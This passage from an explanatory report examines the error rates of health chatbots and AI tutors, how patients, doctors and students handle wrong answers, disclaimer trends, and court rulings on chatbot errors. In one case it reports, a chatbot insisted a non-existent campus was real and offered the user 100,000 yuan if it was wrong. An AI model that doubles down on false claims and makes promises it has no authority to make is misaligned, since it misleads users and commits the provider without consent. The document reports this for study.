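The same answer can pass one of these evaluations and fail another. For example, advice to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if ketones are high, may count as a missed emergency on the four-level scale. It would probably have passed the *BMJ Open* audit, since it sends the reader to a professional. Wu's grader might accept the content but still record a severe omission because the answer didn't mention a test that all three physicians had rated 9.

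Even for a single set of answers, the error rate depends on what graders count as wrong. The rosacea paper cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of older chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe.

Doctors also disagree about the right answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to look again at 15 difficult answers on which people or graders had differed. The physician's choice of urgency was within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. These were the hardest cases, so we can infer little from them about typical ones, but emergencies that don't look like textbook examples are often hard too.

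Comparisons within one test are more trustworthy because every model answers the same questions and has the same graders. The gap between 2.9% and 24.6% in Wu's benchmark therefore shows that the choice of tool matters a great deal. Patients probably don't know where their chatbot falls in that range.

### What people did with good answers

All the tests described so far gave the chatbot a complete description of the problem, but real patients have to write their own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the randomised study of 1,298 people mentioned in the previous section, remains the best evidence on what happens when they do.

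Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the patient in each scenario should consider. Adults in the UK then each worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. Three groups each got a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

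When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models, and its members were also more likely to identify the serious conditions.

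The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists five has more chances of a match. But Bean and colleagues also examined the conversations and found real losses at two points.

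Participants did not always give the model all the relevant information. In conversation with them, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, well below their scores when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which led the model to answer narrowly.

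Many participants also left the right condition out of their final answer even when it had appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions without needing a second source.

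A general disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes would have done little about either loss, because it wouldn't have helped participants work out which symptom they had forgotten to mention or which of two suggestions to keep. It might even have led some to drop a correct suggestion.

These results have two important limits. The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to describe every symptom or to worry about the answer. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Newer models may get more of the missing information by asking for it. In Fraile Navarro's test, 37% of the prose answers contained at least one question to the patient. Such questions should help when people leave out information, but it is less clear that they would help people choose between the conditions a chatbot suggests.

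Testing a health chatbot without real users, even with simulated patients in their place, could easily miss the problems people have with it. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Its results for each scenario were also unrelated to those of real participants on this task.

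### Trust in inaccurate answers

Bean's participants often failed to pick up correct suggestions, and laypeople also seem to have trouble rejecting wrong ones. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* used GPT-3 to answer 150 questions from an online medical service. Four physicians graded the answers and rated 44% of them low in accuracy. Participants in the study found the inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers.

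Three groups of about 100 people then read a selection of AI and doctors' answers. When asked who had written them, they were right about half the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Another group judged 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Asked to imagine being the patient, they said they were about as likely to follow an inaccurate answer (3.85 on a five-point scale) as an accurate one (4.00) or a doctor's (3.68). These differences in likelihood were not statistically significant.

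In the third experiment, the researchers told people that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of the true source. These labels had little effect overall. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's than when they were labeled as AI's, but this made no detectable difference to their trust in inaccurate AI answers.

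Two details weaken the result. The doctors' answers were short, hasty forum posts, some with spelling mistakes, so they were easy for the AI to outdo. The "low accuracy" group also included answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe" correct, which a sensible reader could accept. GPT-3 is old, but that matters less because the study is about readers, and a newer model is unlikely to write less convincingly. The bigger limitation is that people only said what they would do, so the study did not measure whether they relied on the answers.

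### Doctors follow wrong advice and overlook right advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in a chatbot's suggestions. (Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement.) The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

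Half of the doctors got the chatbot's suggestions unchanged. The other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Doctors with the unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points on that score and 18 points in how often a doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right.

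These averages include the three cases with correct suggestions. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, around 28 and 37 points. Those are large losses for doctors who had just spent 20 hours learning to be critical of AI, a far stronger intervention than a disclaimer under the answer. The course may still have prevented some mistakes, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without a chatbot.

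In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American physicians six cases each from their benchmark. The physicians wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier trial that found no significant benefit from GPT-4, although the model did well alone.

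Physicians improved with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left many of the chatbot's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to what they wrote themselves, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the chatbot. Some physicians hardly used the chatbot, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case.

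Bean's and Wu's trials used very different models and tasks as well as participants with different medical training, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from training. Naming a condition is easier to score than a full treatment plan, and GPT-5.4 is much stronger than GPT-4o. A fair test would give laypeople and doctors the same model and cases.

A disclaimer that made doctors more sceptical of every suggestion might also have had opposite effects in the two trials with doctors. It might have helped those in Pakistan who received planted errors, but it could have made the American physicians' plans worse, because they were already ignoring useful advice.

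## How often are AI tutors wrong, and what do learners do with the errors?

A health chatbot mainly has to give the right advice, while an AI tutor has to solve the problem, work out where the student went wrong, suggest a useful next step and perhaps mark the result. Models have become much better at solving problems but are less reliable at judging someone else's reasoning. In the most direct experiment so far, learners reported only about one in seven of the tutor's errors.

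### Solving the problem

The best-known error rates are out of date. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had ChatGPT write worked solutions to algebra and statistics problems as hints for students. About 32% of these solutions failed a quality check. The researchers then had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and kept the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The broadcaster KQED gives the error rates by subject.

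| Subject | One solution | Most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Choosing the most common of a model's answers works if its mistakes vary. Suppose it solves a problem correctly in four of ten attempts. The correct answer is still the most common if the other six answers are all different, but not if the model makes the same mistake six times. Something like the second case must have happened on about one statistics problem in eight.

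Pardos and Bhandari also randomly assigned 274 people to get ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not significant, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better. Because it compared types of help as a whole, it also can't show how much a single wrong hint reduces learning.

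Newer models make fewer plain errors. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the same conceptual questions about forces and motion. GPT-4o got 59% right and the later o3 got 83%, and o3 is now well behind the best models. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a 2025 trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi in five British secondary schools. A model drafted 3,617 messages to pupils, and human tutors checked each one before sending it. The tutors found five factual errors, or 0.1%.

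That figure is probably too low. The tutors looked for errors only among the messages they edited or rewrote, so the count leaves out any errors they approved. The task was also easier than most chatbots' tasks, because the model's instructions included an explanation of the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer. But even if the true rate were ten times as high, it would be little more than 1%.

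An error rate of 1% would still be a step backwards for some pupils, because textbooks and older tutoring programs, as No More Marking points out, have error rates at or near zero. Progress also varies by subject. When researchers at the University of Wollongong tried newer models in a chatbot tutor for law students, the answers were sometimes less accurate than before.

### Finding the student's mistake

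*EduWild* (2026), which examines chatbots that teachers have configured, distinguishes two ways a tutor can misjudge a student's work. A missed error occurs when the chatbot accepts a mistake. In the paper's example, a student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies "Exactly right, well done". A false error occurs when the chatbot marks correct work as wrong, for instance by rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

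Current chatbots usually identify that a student has made a mistake but are worse at locating it. Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, had ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash reply to students in maths tutoring conversations. The chatbots identified that there was a mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases but located it in only 72.5% to 78%. The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the conversations end with a student who is wrong or confused, so a chatbot that always answered "not quite" would also score very well. A small language model scored the replies, and it makes too many mistakes for the differences between the four chatbots to mean much.

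*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of misjudgement in propositional logic, where a program can list every valid step in a proof. Seven models recognised the best next step almost perfectly but had much more trouble with wrong steps and with valid but roundabout ones. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Valid but roundabout steps rejected |
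|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% |
| o3 | 30% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 13% |

One of the wrong steps amounts to a student knowing that a shop is not both closed and lit, and concluding that it is both open and lit. It follows only that the shop is open or unlit. The feedback began "Great job applying double negation here!"

Giving the models the expert's full solution made almost no difference. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, likewise found that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a solution even when given the correct solution. The results in logic may look worse than what a student would find today, because the models are old and each one judged steps it had written itself while playing the student. The error that produced a wrong step may also have led the model to accept it.

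Mistakes in reasoning are hardest to find when the answer is correct. A pupil asked for (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make it −3. The answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested models on real pupils' explanations from Eedi. Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning and raised about four false alarms for each one it caught. False alarms outnumber real cases because the real ones are rare, at about 16 in every 1,000 answers. The model would flag 13 of those 16, and a teacher would have to read about 70 flagged answers to find them.

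### Feedback and marks

A chatbot can find a student's mistake and still give a poor hint. In the test by Al Hannan and colleagues, 46.5% to 63.5% of replies gave a clear next step, the lowest scores of any category.

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, checked all 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students in Munich. About 7% contained an error, an average of between two and three wrong comments per student, although GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions. The researchers counted anything that might mislead a first-semester student, so some of the errors were minor, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Praise for a wrong answer is probably the most harmful kind of false feedback. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research showing that such praise hurts learning and that students find it harder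 to detect than other errors.

Errors could also start with the teacher. In a system like the one Herklotz and colleagues tested, which bases its comments on the lecturers' solutions, a mistake in a solution could reach every student in the course. A badly chosen question can also hide a misconception. In the Eedi data, 71% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning came from two types of question, including the subtraction above. A teacher could expose the false rule by swapping the numbers. There is little evidence on how often AI-drafted lesson plans and quizzes contain errors that teachers miss.

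The prompt can affect AI marking as much as the choice of model. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six current models mark the exams of 28 discrete mathematics students. With a strict prompt, the models' total marks differed from the human ones by 12 to 18 points on average, often because the models gave too little credit for partly correct reasoning. A more generous prompt reduced the gap to between 8 and 14 points. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro it also lowered the correlation with the human totals from 0.58 to 0.34, which made the marks a worse guide to which students had done better.

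Models grade most accurately when they have a detailed list of things to check. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged between 89% and just over 99% of the individual marking criteria correctly, depending on the course. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five leading models marked physics exams without reference solutions and were off by a fifth to a quarter of the available marks.

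Human markers disagree with each other, so not every difference between a model's mark and a human's is the model's error. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compares models with two human graders on two computer science exams. In most runs, the model's marks were closer to each grader's marks than the two graders' marks were to each other.

### What learners do with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could consult it as they liked while working on practice problems. They also had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting mistakes, and were offered a small bonus for using the button.

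*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025) found that participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Participants may have noticed some errors without reporting them, but the scores suggest that most went unnoticed. The 90% miss rate assumed for students in the illustrative methotrexate table is close to the roughly 85% of errors that went unreported in this study.

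Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which works better for experts than for beginners. Participants with less prior knowledge lost more, as did women. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less reported fewer errors. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors, but they may have trusted it less because they knew more statistics, so this doesn't show that a disclaimer would help.

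Learners with some training in a subject still have trouble spotting AI errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44% accuracy on complex clinical material.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners working on twelve maths problems to receive AI feedback that was accurate, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. Learners with accurate feedback improved significantly more than those with none. Surprisingly, so did learners whose feedback was always wrong, but not those whose feedback was wrong half the time.

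The likely explanation is that learners noticed when their feedback was always wrong. They spent longer on the problems and were more confused than learners without feedback, so they may have worked out the mathematics themselves. Feedback that is right half the time is harder to dismiss. A good AI tutor is wrong far less often than that, so its errors should be even harder to notice, but the experiment had no group with an error rate as low as 5%.

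The two experiments had different results for beginners. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but that prior knowledge did not significantly change the effect on learning, whereas it did in the statistics experiment. One possible reason is that the statistics chatbot explained new material, while the maths feedback responded to problems people had already tried. A classroom experiment in Toronto tested whether a disclaimer would help students who received wrong advice from a chatbot tutor.

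### Can finding errors teach?

A tutor that makes mistakes can be better than none. Weijers and colleagues told physics students that their chatbot might get up to 40% of questions wrong, then had them discuss their own mistakes with it. These students scored 73% on a test straight afterwards, compared with 63% for students who had discussed the history of physics instead. Physics graduate students read all 822 conversations about the students' mistakes and found a definitely false statement in nearly 20% of them. Even so, students did about as well on concepts the chatbot had explained wrongly as on those it had explained clearly.

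Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking a concept through matters more than hearing a correct explanation. That may be true, but the comparison group got no help with the physics, so the trial doesn't show that an accurate tutor would have been no better. It also doesn't show that the warning helped, because every student who discussed the physics had received it. In 6% of the conversations, the student seemed to accept a wrong explanation and learn the concept incorrectly.

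*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which studying incorrect examples, usually alongside correct ones, improved understanding, especially when students had to explain what was wrong. The researchers tried something similar with 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. For half the semester, each student solved the hardest homework problem in the usual way, and for the other half, they had ChatGPT solve it and looked for errors in the solution. The researchers had chosen problems that ChatGPT consistently failed to solve properly.

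Students who looked for errors did as well in the midterm and final exams as those who solved the problem instead. The groups differed in only one exercise in four, worth a tenth of the homework marks, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

Students seem to learn from errors when they know to look for one and know enough to find it, preferably with a correct solution for comparison. A teacher can arrange this, but a student doing homework alone with a chatbot isn't told which answers are wrong, even if there is a general disclaimer. Li suggests keeping chatbots out of the first lessons on a topic and using them for revision, when students know enough to object to wrong answers.

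### How long does a wrong explanation last?

A wrong final answer may affect only one exercise, but a student can apply a wrong explanation to every later problem of the same kind. Each use makes the false rule easier to remember, and some problems will seem to confirm it. For example, a student who thinks that subtracting with negatives always gives a negative result will see that (−8) − (−5) is −3, which fits the rule. When a teacher corrects the rule, the student may learn the new one without forgetting the old one, and fall back on the old one in an exam. By then the student may have forgotten that the old rule came from a chatbot, along with any disclaimer that appeared beside it.

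Students can hold on to misconceptions despite a good deal of teaching. In the experiment by Weijers and colleagues, physics students about halfway through an introductory semester answered only about half of the basic questions on force and motion correctly before they talked to the chatbot. But many misconceptions about motion come from years of everyday experience, and an error learned from a single chatbot explanation may be much easier to correct.

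No experiment appears to have followed learners long enough to show whether they retain a chatbot's errors. Li and colleagues measured performance on practice problems, Weijers and colleagues tested students immediately, and Steinbach and colleagues left long-term effects to future research. The Purdue study lasted a semester, but its students knew they were looking for errors. A trial in Turkish high schools tested students after taking the chatbot away but did not track particular errors.

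In a direct test, researchers would plant an error, correct it at the end of the lesson for half the learners, and question everyone again a month later. An ethics committee might reasonably object to leaving the other half uncorrected for that long. Researchers could instead compare students who happened to receive an AI tutor's errors in ordinary use with classmates who did not.

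## Which disclaimers do products carry, and do they shift responsibility?

Patients and students often miss a chatbot's errors, so companies warn them that errors occur. They can put the warning in the answer itself, in a fixed line on the screen or in the terms of service. The placement matters because researchers who found that medical disclaimers had nearly vanished looked only at answers, while a Chinese court cleared a company partly on the basis of what it displayed on the screen.

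### Where a disclaimer can stand

When a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" is part of the answer, the model generates it like the rest of the text. The disclaimer therefore may not always appear, and retraining the model can change how often it does, even if the developer didn't intend that. The model can tailor the disclaimer to the question, and anyone who copies the whole answer copies the disclaimer too.

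Some disclaimers are fixed lines, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", that the program around the model displays whatever the model writes. In 2025 the English version of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek used "AI-generated, for reference only". Such a line is lost when a student pastes an answer into an essay. It also doesn't carry over when a company builds its own homework or health app on the same model, so the company has to write a new one.

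OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 told users not to treat answers as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and made them responsible for checking an answer before using it. For most users outside Europe, the terms also capped OpenAI's liability for a claim at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the past year, whichever was more. Such clauses do little to protect someone with chest pain, who has probably never read them, and are mainly useful in a later dispute about who pays.

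### What researchers counted

The figures on the decline in disclaimers come from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 health questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 each on emergencies, medicines, mental health, test results, and symptoms and treatment. They also used 1,500 images (mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions) with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Between February and April 2025, they gave each model every question and image three times. The table shows the results for the text questions by model release year.

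| Release year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The decline is less steady than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. In the 2024 group, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged a little over 1%, with each model weighted equally. Most developers' models had almost stopped giving disclaimers by 2024, a year earlier than the table implies.

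The paper reports that the share of answers about images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin. The other three models from 2025 almost never included one. Averaging all four equally gives about 10%, so the rate for images roughly halved.

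Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", because it doesn't mention the model's limits. About 1% of answers met their definition, but some of the other 99% may still have suggested seeking help. The researchers also sent their questions through a programming interface, where no fixed disclaimer line appears, so their counts can't show whether products display fewer warnings.

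The disclaimers were also unevenly spread. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medicines. Across all the models and years, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medicines. It is hard to see why answers about medicines should have the fewest disclaimers, since a wrong dose can kill. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies' policies may focus on emotionally sensitive subjects.

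Models that interpreted the images more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have felt less need for the warning as their models improved. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, and the companies do not publish their reasons for such changes.

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found that 97% of answers advised seeing a professional, which looks like the opposite result. In July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered 227 real messages that patients had sent to online doctors. GPT-4o then rated all 908 answers by the strongest advice each contained. Two doctors rated a sample, and their agreement with GPT-4o was moderate to substantial.

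| Step | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No disclaimer and no referral | "You may try resting at home." |
| 2 | A general disclaimer | "Please note, I am not a doctor." |
| 3 | Advice to see a doctor if the problem persists or worsens | "If your pain persists or gets worse, you should see a doctor." |
| 4 | Advice to see a doctor | "You should make an appointment with your GP." |
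| 5 | Advice to get help urgently | "Seek medical attention immediately" |

Both results can be right. An answer whose only safeguard is "see your GP" gets a 4 from Reis but counts as having no disclaimer for Sharma and colleagues. Reis's scale also can't be used to count explicit disclaimers, because an answer with both "I am not a doctor" and "see your GP" gets a 4 too. The questions also differed, since Reis kept only messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person. "See a doctor" is the natural reply to most of those messages, but a less obvious one to a question about whether two drugs interact.

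All four models gave stronger advice when the problem was more urgent, but the advice was not always strong enough. GPT-4o recommended urgent help in only 23 answers, two of them to people with low-urgency problems. At least 19 of the 40 people with the most urgent problems therefore got no advice to hurry, although GPT-4o told 38 of the 40 to see a doctor. (Some of those problems needed timely rather than immediate care, so not every one of these answers was a mistake.)

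Advice to see a doctor is probably more useful than a statement that the chatbot isn't one, because it gives the reader something to do. But the man who stayed at home with a transient ischaemic attack had also read that he should tell his doctor. The advice varies with the urgency of the problem, not with whether the answer is wrong. Reis did not check the answers for accuracy.

### What the rules demand

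Most of the recent rules require an AI label, and none of those below sets a maximum error rate for a chatbot's answers.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | AI label | Disclaimer about errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| China's interim measures on generative AI services | In force since 2023 | Covered by separate rules | Yes, as a court in Hangzhou reads the provider's duties | Effort to improve it |
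| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Applies since August 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| California's AB 3030 | In force since January 2025 | Yes, unless a professional reviews the message | No | No |
| England's product safety standards for schools | Official guidance | Not the main concern | Not the main concern | Testing, but no error limit |

China's labelling measures require a visible label on AI-generated text, in the text or the interface around it, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The older interim measures require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, this is a duty to make an effort, not a guarantee that answers are right. In China, a line such as "AI-generated, for reference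 only" can therefore serve legally as both the label and part of the warning.

In the EU, companies must design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images and sound that their systems generate. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, or 2 December for marks from systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

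The Commission has also written non-binding guidelines on how to comply. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies can't meet the duty with a notice buried in terms and conditions, or with a general banner saying that a website's services use AI. A chatbot that gives health guidance may have to repeat the notice during the conversation. The Commission approved the text in July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

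One stated purpose of the EU notice is to help people avoid relying too much on AI. It may help a patient who thinks a nurse is answering in a hospital's chat window, but someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a rash already knows it is AI.

Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest, including public health. This duty does not cover a private answer to the person who asked, or text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must be competent to judge the content, have enough time and information, and be free to change or reject it.

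The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose. These include some systems used in education, such as those that mark exams or decide admissions, but probably not a chatbot that only explains calculus. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

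California's AB 3030 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to include a notice when they use generative AI to message patients about their health. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), the notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, on the screen throughout an online chat, and at both the start and the end of a phone message. The law calls the notice a disclaimer, but it only has to say that AI generated the message. Providers must also explain how to reach a human, which may help patients more than the label does because it gives them someone to ask. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills, or answers a patient gets from ChatGPT at home.

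California exempts a clinic from including the label and the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. This makes sense if the reviewer catches the errors, but the law does not describe what a proper review involves, whereas the EU guidelines do for their own exemption. The trial of planted errors in Pakistan suggests that a tired doctor approving a queue of drafts would miss some errors, which patients would then receive without the label.

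A separate Californian bill, AB 1979, addresses the role of the human reviewer. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the version of July 2026, when the bill was still before the state Senate. That version would require health facilities to take reasonable steps so that professionals can still exercise independent judgement when they use AI. An earlier version would also have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, but legislators removed this requirement. The bill's author cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

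England's Department for Education has standards for generative AI products in schools, which it first published as expectations in January 2025 and revised a year later. They cover areas including filtering harmful content, monitoring what pupils do, privacy, security and testing, and the revision added pupils' cognitive and emotional development. They are guidance for schools and suppliers, not a statute. Suppliers must test their products, but a tutor that taught the product rule incorrectly in one lesson out of a hundred would not break any numerical limit.

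### Two rulings on false answers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund.

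In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had carelessly given a customer false information through its chatbot, and the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also gave no weight to the chatbot's link to the correct policy, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another or that they should have to double-check it.

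The tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer can protect a company, and its decision mentions no warning on the chatbot. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the rules that form part of its contract with passengers, but it never submitted the relevant part, so the tribunal could not consider whether those terms would have helped. The airline also provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the false answer may not have come from a large language model.

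The Hangzhou Internet Court did consider a provider's warnings. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 浙江法治报 that includes a comment by a division head of the court, describes the case. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. Liang then pasted in admissions information from the college's website. The chatbot responded that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

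The court dismissed the claim and announced the ruling on its WeChat account on 29 December 2025. It had not published the full judgment when CTILS's analysis appeared in February 2026. The court held that the offer of compensation was not binding, because an AI system has no legal capacity to make promises and the company had not used it to make one. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove the company was at fault.

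The court said a provider has three duties: to keep illegal and toxic content out of its answers, to warn users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and to use the industry's usual techniques to make answers more accurate. The company had placed notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and prominently in the interface, and had used retrieval, among other measures. The court concluded that the company had taken reasonable care.

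The warnings were part of the company's defence, but they were not enough by themselves, because the court also looked at what the company had done to reduce errors. Liang would probably have lost even without the warnings. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that a user must show both fault and actual harm. Liang gave no evidence for his claim that the false information had made him miss his chance to apply, and the court found that it had not materially influenced his decision.

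The two rulings come from different legal systems and concern different kinds of error. Air Canada misstated its own policy, which it knew and could easily have checked. The Chinese company's general chatbot made a mistake about a college the company didn't run. A hospital chatbot that gives the wrong visiting hours for the hospital's wards, or a university chatbot that gives the wrong date for one of the university's exams, resembles the first case. A general chatbot that gets a drug dose or a derivative wrong is closer to the second.

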